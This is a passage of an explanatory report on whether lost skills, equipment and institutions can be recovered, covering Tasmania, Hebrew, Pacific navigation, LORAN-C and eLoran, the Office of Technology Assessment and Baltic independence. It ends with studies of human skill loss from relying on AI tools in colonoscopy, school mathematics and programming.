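In the model, this loss is reversible. If the pool returned to 4,000 after ten generations of decline, the complex skill would regain its old level in about six more generations. But the equation applies only while somebody still practises the skill. Once everyone has given it up, there is no best practitioner to copy, however large the population grows, and people must reinvent the skill or learn it from outsiders.

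### Objections to the Tasmanian case

The rival view is that Tasmanians may have had simple tools because they needed nothing more. Dwight Read (2006) raised it in the subtitle of *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, which offers a choice between "maladaptive imitation" and "adequate technology". According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, Read also pointed to small populations that maintain highly complex technologies. Read (2012) argued that neither the Tasmanian data nor data on fishing in Oceania support the model. In *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, Read and Andersson add that the model reduces the whole evolution of tools to the statistical fact that a larger population is more likely to contain highly skilled people.

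Henrich had anticipated the suggestion that Tasmanian tools were adequate. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived off similar animals in a colder climate, and they had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn capes and good canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. This makes it hard to believe that climate alone made better tools pointless in Tasmania, but it does not prove that Tasmanians once had such tools and lost them.

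Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) make the more damaging argument on that question in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Henrich's list covers things that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed". They reply that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these are easy to make by rubbing a broken long bone on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to learn. If a shortage of learners had been the cause, those skills should have been lost first.

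The critics also dispute the assumption that everybody copies the best person in the group. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. When Vaesen simulated populations that learned only in this way, or that copied whatever was most common, population size made no difference to skill. In Henrich's model, learning partly from parents slows all change but leaves the threshold where it was. That result depends on his assumption that nothing is lost when children learn from their parents, which is generous for a skill that is hard to copy.

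Vaesen and colleagues also point out that a group that loses its best net-makers can practise longer, or accept worse nets, especially if it now has fewer people to feed. Henrich's explanation requires people to drop the difficult skill for an easier one, which is only one of the things they might do.

Tests on real societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on the complexity of tools. Only two supported a population effect, and both looked at food-producing societies. Mark Collard, one of the critics, also led a study that supports the effect. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits.

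*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment whose results went against Henrich. Successive groups of participants made paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four predecessors. Of these participants, only those who had seen one predecessor's planes improved on earlier flight distances. The others had better planes to copy, but perhaps too many to keep in mind. But people working alone improved about as much as those who had seen one predecessor's planes, so making paper planes may be too easy to represent a skill that needs a teacher.

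Tasmania is therefore a weak example of a society that lost knowledge because its population was small. The mechanism is more plausible where learners seek out the best practitioner and cannot work the skill out alone, as in a trade with masters and apprentices. These objections do not apply to cases where no practitioners remain.

### Hebrew, Pacific navigation and the languages of Tasmania

From roughly the third or fourth century until the late nineteenth, children did not grow up speaking Hebrew at home. But Jews went on praying, studying and writing letters in it, so its grammar and a large vocabulary survived in texts that many people could still read aloud. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who settled in Jerusalem in 1881, brought up his son to speak only Hebrew, and schools in the Jewish settlements began to teach in it. Within a few decades, children were speaking it to each other with ease.

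People had never stopped reading Hebrew texts, which must have made it much easier to revive Hebrew as a spoken language. The revival was incomplete. The revivers had to coin words for modern things and choose between several traditions of pronunciation, and their pupils' speech took on features of Yiddish and other languages. Nobody can now hear how people in ancient Judea talked in everyday life. But modern Hebrew serves all the daily purposes that the old language did.

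By the 1970s no Hawaiian still practised wayfinding, the art of crossing open ocean by the stars, the swells and the flight of birds, and Hawaii had no extensive library on the subject. When the Polynesian Voyaging Society built a traditional double-hulled canoe, the *Hōkūleʻa*, it had to look to Micronesia for a navigator. It found Mau Piailug, from the small island of Satawal, who had learned from his grandfather. In 1976 he guided the canoe more than 2,000 miles from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian, studied the sky in a planetarium and then learned from Piailug at sea. He navigated the same route in 1980.

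Piailug could correct a learner's mistakes, which a book cannot do. But he taught the navigation of his own islands, and Thompson developed a different system from it. Hawaii regained the ability to find distant land without instruments, a functional replacement for the lost knowledge. If the old Hawaiian navigators had chants or star names that nobody recorded, those were not recovered.

The first languages of Tasmania fared far worse than Hebrew. As disease and violence destroyed the communities that spoke these languages, colonists wrote down word lists, often carelessly, and very little grammar. Aboriginal Tasmanians have since built palawa kani from what remains of several of them. It is a living language and it belongs to them, but the separate languages their ancestors spoke cannot be recovered from the lists, and peoples whose languages nobody wrote down have no lists to work from.

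### What can be found again

General facts about nature do not depend on anybody remembering them, so people can rediscover them. Even if every teacher is dead, learners can discover their mistakes from the results. A wayfinder who misreads the swells misses the island, and a faulty batch of Fogbank fails its tests. Piailug saved the Hawaiians a great deal of time, perhaps generations, but they could still have observed where the stars rise without him.

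If a language's word for the wallaby is lost, studying wallabies will not reveal it or confirm a guess, because speakers could have called the animal almost anything. The same is true of the tune of a song or the terms of a spoken promise. These things depend on what particular people happened to say or decide, so their loss is truly irreversible once no record survives and no one remembers them.

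A missing record may turn up later, but a record may also survive after everyone who could use it is gone. About two dozen wooden objects carry rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, but slave raids and epidemics in the 1860s killed the islanders who might have explained it, and no one has convincingly read it since. Scholars learned to read Egyptian hieroglyphs because they had the Rosetta Stone, which includes a Greek translation, and Coptic, a late form of the Egyptian language.

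Working knowledge usually includes some things that can be rediscovered and some that can't. A furnaceman at a closed steelworks might have made good steel from poor ore by a method he never explained. With enough money and time, metallurgists could find that method again, or a better one, but they could not find out which nights he had agreed with the village downwind to run the furnace.

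## Dismantled equipment and vanished institutions

Sometimes a technology's equipment is lost even though the knowledge behind it survives. The United States guided ships and aircraft by radio from the ground for decades, and engineers still know how to do it. In 2010 the US Coast Guard switched off its transmitters because satellites had replaced them, and crews began taking down the masts. The American and British governments have since decided that satellite navigation needs a backup, but neither has finished building one.

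### Finding a position by radio

LORAN-C, short for long-range navigation, was a network of ground stations that sent precisely timed radio pulses. A ship's receiver measured the difference in arrival time between pulses from two stations. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if stations A and B transmit together and A's pulse arrives 100 microseconds after B's, the ship is 30 kilometres farther from A than from B. All the places where that is true lie on one curve on the chart. A third station gives a second curve, and the ship is where the two cross. One station is not enough to fix a ship's position, but it can set the clock of a receiver at a known, fixed location.

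GPS, the American satellite system, also works by timing signals. Its satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint on arrival that a small transmitter nearby can drown them out or imitate them. Ground stations are much closer and more powerful, which makes both kinds of attack harder.

Phone networks and stock exchanges also set their clocks by satellite. Britain's September 2026 space strategy estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost the country £1.4 billion in one day and £7.64 billion in a week. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for ground-based backups, quotes the strategy at length in *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026). PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing.

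### The American shutdown

President Obama declared LORAN-C obsolete in May 2009. It cost about $35 million a year, and few people still used it. That October, Congress allowed the system to be closed if the head of the Coast Guard certified that this would not harm safety at sea and the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that nobody needed the stations as a backup to GPS (*LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a US government page on the legislation). Both had done so by January 2010, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup* (2010).

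The Loran-C navigation system had 18 stations in the continental United States, 6 in Alaska and 24 monitoring sites, according to a Federal Register notice (2010). The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) announced that the shutdown would begin around 8 February and that every station would stop transmitting by 1 October. In April, contractors brought down a 1,350-foot mast at Port Clarence, Alaska. On 15 October, two weeks after the deadline for the last signal, a new law required the Department of Homeland Security to conclude a study of whether the country needed a backup for GPS.

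In December 2014 Congress temporarily barred the Coast Guard from dismantling or disposing of the remaining LORAN-C stations, but it replaced that rule with different guidance in February 2016. By then many people hoped to reuse the sites for enhanced Loran, or eLoran, a modern version with better clocks and a data channel for corrections. eLoran can locate a ship to within about 20 metres, compared with several hundred for LORAN-C.

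In December 2018 Congress went further and told the Secretary of Transportation to provide for a land-based backup to GPS timing, "subject to the availability of appropriations". According to RNT Foundation's *National Timing Security and Resilience Act sent to President* (2018), the target date was 2020 and the act provided no funding, although Congress had separately provided $10 million for a demonstration. In 2022 Congress removed the word "land-based" from the requirement, according to a note in the U.S. Code, so a system in space could now satisfy it.

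The question was still open in June 2026, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on it. *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (Inside GNSS, 2026) describes the hearing as part of a search for complementary systems. *Conservative Groups Push For Ground-Based Navigation Tech* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that conservative, technology and national security groups were still urging the administration to support ground-based alternatives.

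The armed forces have their own projects but coordinate them poorly. Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported in October 2026 that the services were developing alternatives to GPS separately, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented*. A council that Congress created to oversee the work can recommend budgets, but each service controls its own budget.

The closure was not necessarily a mistake. At $35 million a year, sixteen more years of LORAN-C would have cost about $560 million and left the country with an ageing system that hardly anyone had a receiver for. Closing it may turn out cheaper than keeping it, even if the government eventually pays for a new network. The greater loss is probably the years without a backup, which a new network cannot restore. Keeping the masts and the land without transmitting would have preserved some quasi-option value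 for less money, and the 2014 rule did this for a little over a year.

### Bringing back a course

In 1998 the US Naval Academy announced it would drop its course in celestial navigation, the art of finding a position from the sun and stars. It brought the subject back in the 2015–16 academic year, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS, but students received brief lessons instead of the old full course.

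This reversal was easy because nearly everything it required still existed. Navigators measure a star's height above the horizon with a sextant and look up its position in an almanac, which government offices still published every year. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, because its graduates have to pass a Coast Guard licence examination that includes it. The Naval Academy could also act alone, because an officer who learns to use a sextant can find the ship's position whether or not anyone on other ships can.

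The course restored only part of what satellites provide. A sextant needs a clear sky, gives a position to within a mile or two at best, and cannot provide the timing signal that phone networks need. A few hours of teaching also don't make a practised navigator, and traditional navigation is becoming less common at sea. gCaptain's *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* attributes the declining use of paper charts to a loss of traditional skills among seafarers. The Vanguard USA reports that the US Navy is developing a receiver that fixes a ship's position from stars, planets and satellites on predictable orbits, to replace sightings by eye.

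### Bringing back a network

Britain has gone further than the United States in planning a new ground-based system, and its plans show why a network is harder to restore than a course. On 31 October 2014 the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland began a trial eLoran service for ships. Their transmitter, at Anthorn in Cumbria, worked with eight others in northwest Europe. Trinity House's *Enhanced Loran discontinued* (2015), a notice to mariners from the lighthouse authority for England and Wales, announced that the trial would end on 31 December 2015. The French and Norwegian transmitters were shutting down that day, and the system could not give a position without them.

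RNT Foundation's *Loran Off Air In Most of Europe* (2016) says the French and Norwegian governments had not found enough users to justify the expense. George Shaw of the lighthouse authorities also cited cost, according to gCaptain. Much like a Southern railway before 1886, Britain could maintain its own part of the network, but the value of that part depended on neighbours who were leaving. The British transmitter at Anthorn stayed on the air and could still broadcast the time.

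The British government now intends to own a whole eLoran network. *eLoran Programme* (2025), a notice to potential suppliers from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets targets of a first service by the start of 2028 and full operation by 2030, but states that these dates are not a firm commitment. The previous service lasted fourteen months, and even if the government meets the new dates, Britain will have been without one for at least twelve years.

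#### Sites and masts

The plan calls for six transmitters, five of them at new locations: Northern Ireland, Shetland, the Outer Hebrides, East Anglia or Dover, and southwest Cornwall. The sixth would replace the existing transmitter at Anthorn. According to Inside GNSS's *UK Moving Ahead, Wants Input on eLoran Program*, each site would have a 200-metre-tall antenna, a 1.1-megawatt transmitter and three caesium atomic clocks, and would have to run for 48 hours without grid power.

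The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £71 million for the eLoran programme in November 2025. By the official estimate, the economy would lose that much in about 73 minutes without satellite navigation. But eLoran would prevent losses only for people with a suitable receiver. The full network may also cost more than £71 million, since the announcement describes the money as funding to "begin work".

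The stations also have to agree on the time without GPS, or the backup would fail along with it. The UK government's *UK Space Strategy Technical Delivery Annex* (2026) therefore funds work on a chain of equipment to generate and synchronise eLoran's timing, and a satellite link, TOUCAN, to carry time from the national clocks. Both share a £52 million budget with other navigation research.

#### Spectrum

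The radio band caused less difficulty. *Spectrum access for Enhanced Long Range Navigation eLoran systems*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that no suitable licence existed for eLoran between 90 and 110 kilohertz. The Ministry of Defence could use the band at Anthorn under a Crown exemption, but a civilian operator could not. Ofcom proposed a new licence in May 2023. Regulators can create a missing licence with a consultation and some drafting. If Ofcom had licensed the band to other users in the meantime, the government might have had to buy them out or move them.

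#### Receivers and the people who make them

eLoran transmitters are useful only to ships with working receivers. At the end of 2015, Trinity House told mariners across northwest Europe to switch off their eLoran and LORAN-C receivers because they would no longer work correctly. Shipowners had little reason to buy receivers after that, and governments have little reason to run transmitters whose signals nobody receives. As in the example of the 100 users and two standards, both use and disuse of the system sustain themselves.

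Even a shipowner who wants eLoran cannot simply add a separate unit to the bridge. Tasiemski (2026), in *An Imperative Case for eLoran*, explains that navigation equipment on modern ships is part of an integrated system that also connects to the autopilot and engine controls. The whole system must meet international standards, and the ship's certificates and insurance depend on them. Tasiemski is arguing for eLoran, so he has no reason to exaggerate this obstacle. Inside GNSS reports that certification also means very long lead times for any new system in commercial aviation.

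Few firms still make the equipment. In November 2025 the department bought miniature receivers and antennas from Roke Manor Research for £800,000 without a competition. DSIT's *eLoran Antenna and Receiver systems* (2025) justifies this by stating that Roke is the only British manufacturer of eLoran receivers and owns the rights to the design. The department also gave Chronos Technology a £200,000 contract for prototype timing receivers. DSIT's *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026) describes Chronos as the only supplier developing a system with suitable capability. These are small sums, but a government with one possible supplier has little bargaining power and would face a long delay if that firm stopped making the equipment.

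All of this is costly reversal, since nothing in the network was unique. A large customer can shorten the wait by ordering something smaller than a national system. The UK armed forces, for instance, have commissioned a portable version of eLoran, which the manufacturer QinetiQ is to have ready for deployment by April 2028, according to the UK government's *UK armed forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech* (2026).

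### The parts of an institution

Institutions also have parts that can survive or disappear separately. A food inspectorate, for example, has trained staff and the legal power to enter a kitchen and close it. Over the years, the staff build working relations with laboratories, councils and restaurant owners, so they hear about problems before anyone files a complaint. The inspectorate also has public trust, so people accept its findings, including unwelcome ones. And it has a constituency, such as consumers or the better restaurants, that would defend it if a government tried to close it.

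Suppose a government closes the inspectorate and a later government wants it back ten years later. A new statute restores the legal powers when it takes effect. It can also fund salaries, although hiring and training take longer. Legislators can make trust in the inspectors more likely, for example by protecting them from political dismissal, but they can't require it. Working relations form only as people deal with one another. The constituency is the hardest to restore by statute, because the statute usually needs its support to pass.

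### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Committees requested studies, and the office's analysts produced about 750 of them with outside experts, usually setting out several policy options without choosing one. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, ended the office's funding. It closed on 29 September that year, with a staff of 143 and an annual budget of about $22 million.

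Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. House appropriators approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The legal and financial obstacles are therefore minor, at least by the standards of the federal government.

The original staff would be harder to bring back. An analyst who was 40 when the office closed is now 71. Congress could hire new scientists and economists fairly easily, and they could read the old reports online to see what a finished study looked like. But the reports don't contain tacit knowledge, such as how to turn a committee chairman's vague worry into a question that a study can answer. Most of the legislators and aides who requested the studies have also left, so a new office would have to explain its purpose to their successors.

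Even while the Office of Technology Assessment existed, some Republicans thought it biased, especially after its sceptical reports on missile defence in the 1980s, and others complained that its studies arrived too late to affect a vote. Its strongest supporters were legislators who used its work and researchers who admired it, but few voters had heard of it. This support was probably too limited to save the office in 1995, and it has not been enough to reopen it. Congress has the means and authority to reopen the office but lacks the motive, so for now the loss is practically irreversible.

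The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It began technology assessments as a pilot in 2002 and created a team for science, technology assessment and analytics in 2019. That year, a National Academy of Public Administration review for Congress recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and did not recommend reviving OTA. Strengthening GAO had practical advantages, because it already had staff, access to agencies and a reputation that a new office would need years to build.

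Whether GAO's team replaces OTA depends on what one thinks OTA was for. If OTA was meant to give Congress competent reports on technology, GAO now does much of that. But GAO is an audit agency under a single head, the Comptroller General, and most of its work examines how government programmes perform. OTA answered to a board of legislators from both parties who decided together which questions to take up. Members of Congress don't have the same role in GAO's work, though its reports can be just as accurate.

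### The Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence after about five decades, though restoring a state would seem far harder than restoring an office of 143 people. The Soviet Union occupied all three in June 1940 and annexed them that August. Germany held them for most of 1941 to 1944, and then Soviet rule returned. Lithuania declared its independence restored on 11 March 1990. Latvia began a transition to independence that May and completed it on 21 August 1991, a day after Estonia declared its own. The Soviet government recognised all three on 6 September.

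The Baltic states claimed to be restoring states that had never legally ceased to exist. The United States had announced in July 1940 that it would not recognise the Soviet annexation, and many other Western governments took the same position with varying firmness. Baltic diplomats therefore kept working abroad for countries that no longer governed any territory. Ernst Jaakson, who had represented Estonia in New York since the 1930s, became its ambassador to the United States in 1991, at the age of 86.

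The three Baltic governments cited legal continuity when they refused a share of the Soviet Union's foreign debt, arguing that their states had never lawfully belonged to it. Legal continuity also allowed them to claim their pre-war property. Britain had sold the gold that the Baltic states deposited in London before the war, but it gave them an equivalent amount in the early 1990s. Because gold is interchangeable, this was a functional replacement that nobody had much reason to dispute.

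Some of the people involved in the restoration were exiles. Valdas Adamkus, who fled Lithuania as a young man and spent his career at the US Environmental Protection Agency, became Lithuania's president in 1998. Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, a professor in Canada, became president of Latvia the following year. Inside the three countries, someone who was 20 in 1940 was 71 in 1991 and could remember living in an independent country as an adult. Very few such people would have been alive if the restoration had come twenty years later.

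But exiles and the elderly could not run three governments alone. The Soviet republics had ministries, schools, universities and courts, many of which worked at least partly in the national languages, and the restored states took over much of this system. They had to retrain officials who had learned Soviet law and replace some of them. The new states were therefore not purely a return to the old ones, because their residual capability came from the occupation as well as from the period before it.

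People in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also did not want all their former institutions back, since all three countries were under authoritarian rule by 1940. In 1993 Latvia returned to its democratic constitution of 1922, which a coup had suspended in 1934. Estonia and Lithuania wrote new constitutions in 1992.

Baltic independence had enormous popular support. On 23 August 1989, up to two million people formed a human chain across the three countries, whose combined population was about eight million. OTA never had support on anything like that scale. But many Baltic people had wanted independence for decades, and they got it only after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and then the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 gave them the opportunity. The comparison suggests that an intact statute has little effect without people who want to use it, and that popular support can preserve a claim until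 someone is able to act on it. It doesn't show that a strong constituency matters more than the difficulty of the reversal.

Legal continuity also excluded people. Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship to those who had held it in 1940 and their descendants. Hundreds of thousands of residents who had arrived under Soviet rule, and their children born there, did not automatically qualify, and many became stateless. Lithuania, which had fewer such residents, offered citizenship to nearly everyone living there.

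Some losses were truly irreversible. During the German occupation, the Nazis and local collaborators murdered more than nine-tenths of Lithuania's Jews. Before the war, these communities had supported Yiddish schools, newspapers, theatres and religious academies, many of them in Vilnius. The restored Lithuanian state could return a building or fund a museum, but it could not bring back the people who had made up those institutions.

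### When the lost body would have ordered the reversal

Equipment can be dismantled without removing anyone's authority to rebuild it. After the LORAN-C network closed, Congress could still vote for a backup and the Department of Transportation could still build one. When an institution disappears, the power to restore it may disappear too. An abolished city council, for example, cannot vote to re-establish itself. Some other authority has to do it, and that authority may prefer things as they are. People who lose influence to AI systems could face a similar difficulty.

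After OTA closed, Congress still had the power to reopen it but had lost some of its ability to judge what it was missing. A body that studies the consequences of technology is well placed to notice when a legislature misunderstands them, and without it the legislature may not realise it has a problem. Outside researchers can point this out, but they have to get Congress's attention first.

The Baltic states lost the institutions that had the authority to reverse their annexation. In the summer of 1940 the Soviet occupiers held elections with only approved candidates, and the resulting parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union. Fifty years later, no pre-war parliament existed that could withdraw the request. Estonia had a government in exile, but it controlled nothing at home. The supreme councils of the Baltic Soviet republics finally moved to restore independence, after Gorbachev had allowed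 contested elections to them in 1990.

This left a legal puzzle, since a council created under Soviet law was claiming that Soviet law had never validly applied. Lithuania's council dealt with it on the evening of 11 March 1990 by restoring the 1938 constitution, to establish that the pre-war state still existed. It then suspended that constitution and adopted a provisional one.

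## Evidence that relying on AI weakens skills, and what is known about recovery

People have worked with today's AI tools for only a few years, and most studies of the effect on their skills cover minutes or months. Several studies found that people who had used AI did worse without it. The kind of damage varied, and different kinds need different remedies.

A doctor who used to spot small growths by eye but now misses them has lost a skill, and may regain it with practice. A trainee who has always worked with software that marks the growths may never have learned to spot them, a problem some medical educators call never-skilling, and needs to be taught. People may also do worse for a few minutes after losing a tool only because they have got used to its help, and a short wait or some easy practice might be enough for them to recover.

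Output can also fall when AI is withdrawn, even if workers' skills are undamaged. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled non-technical consultants to do data science. The consultants could no longer do this work after losing access to the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an exoskeleton. A firm that sells such work depends on AI even if its staff have lost no skills.

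### Endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

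*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software turned on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

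The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that chance could explain. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, and doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after.

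The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods without a group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed between autumn and winter may explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and longer-term trends as possibilities. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate, though the patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it.

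Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks that others probably remain (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). Zhou also finds it unclear whether the later patients who had an unaided examination were chosen at random. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The overall detection rate of 25.7% was low compared with the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors who start with a higher rate.

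In comments to The Hospitalist, the researchers replied that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which makes a fluke at one clinic a less likely explanation. They also said the drop was larger in centres with higher starting rates, but this adds little, because a centre whose starting rate was unusually high by chance would tend to fall back anyway.

Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have been searching less thoroughly rather than losing a skill. People with nearly three decades of experience would be unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Zhou cites an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on, and that habit could carry over to days when it was off. A habit might also be easier to correct than a lost skill.

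### Endoscopists in Norway

A Norwegian trial tested doctors after they had stopped using the software altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because the national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

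| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues had expected doctors to learn from the software and to keep finding more polyps without it. The inexperienced doctors found more while they were using it, but afterwards neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

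The inexperienced doctors are harder to assess. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary experience may have improved their work enough to hide some harm caused by the software. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Their final patients were older and had more symptoms than the earlier ones.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, and the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial did not measure unaided performance during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether its doctors got worse and recovered or never got worse. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection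 after doctors began using such software, although the doctors' growing experience again makes the result hard to interpret.

### Mathematics students in Turkey

The strongest evidence that AI can stop people learning comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school, covering about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe the experiment in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and published it in a journal in 2025. The school was in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat window connected to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers and drew on material from teachers. A control group had only its usual resources, such as the textbook.

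PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When everyone then took an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group.

These pupils were learning new material, so most of the gap is probably material they never learned. The tutoring version removed this harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than those who used the textbook, even though their practice scores were more than double the control group's. Judged by practice scores alone, both AI groups would have seemed well ahead.

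The experiment covered one school and an early model, and the exam gap does not show whether the GPT Base group caught up later. AI help doesn't always slow learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive ChatGPT hints, human tutors' hints or no hints while they worked on mathematics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-hint group.

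### Programmers learning a new library

In research done at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, Shen and Tamkin tested whether working adults also learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Both groups then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

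The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though it is closer to 15%. Both percentages are shares of the total marks, whereas the 17% in the Turkish experiment is relative to the control group's score, so the two 17% figures do not represent effects of the same size. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. AI did not make the work significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

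From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How programmers used AI | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
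| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who ask how a piece of code works may be more curious to begin with and might have scored well without AI. The table is therefore only weak evidence that people can use AI and still learn.

Anthropic notes in its summary that the quiz covered concepts the programmers had used only minutes before. The experiment shows that the programmers who used AI learned less during the task, but not how much either group would remember a month later. It also did not test the coding agents that many programmers now use, which write and run whole programs with little input. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with such tools, since users no longer have to work out what to ask.

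Their pilot studies also showed that it can be hard to get people to work without AI. In the first, 35% of those told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules. Employers who set aside time for practice without AI may also need to check that people aren't using it.

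*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports that beginners who trained with a code generator did about as well on a test without it as those who had trained without one. A week later they did slightly better than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their training included modifying code by hand, which may have given them the practice that programmers miss when they only paste in answers.

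Evidence over longer periods is less direct. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks signs of AI-style practice in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users with stronger signs improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two selective international competitions, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. Among people who joined in the AI era and reached the ICPC, those who shifted further towards AI-style practice did better in work without AI. The study suggests that qualifying rounds without AI select people who use it to learn rather than to avoid learning. But it did not assign anyone to use AI, so people who were already improving slowly may have turned to AI more.

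### Just after the help stops

After using AI, adults can do worse on their own, even at things they learned years ago. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

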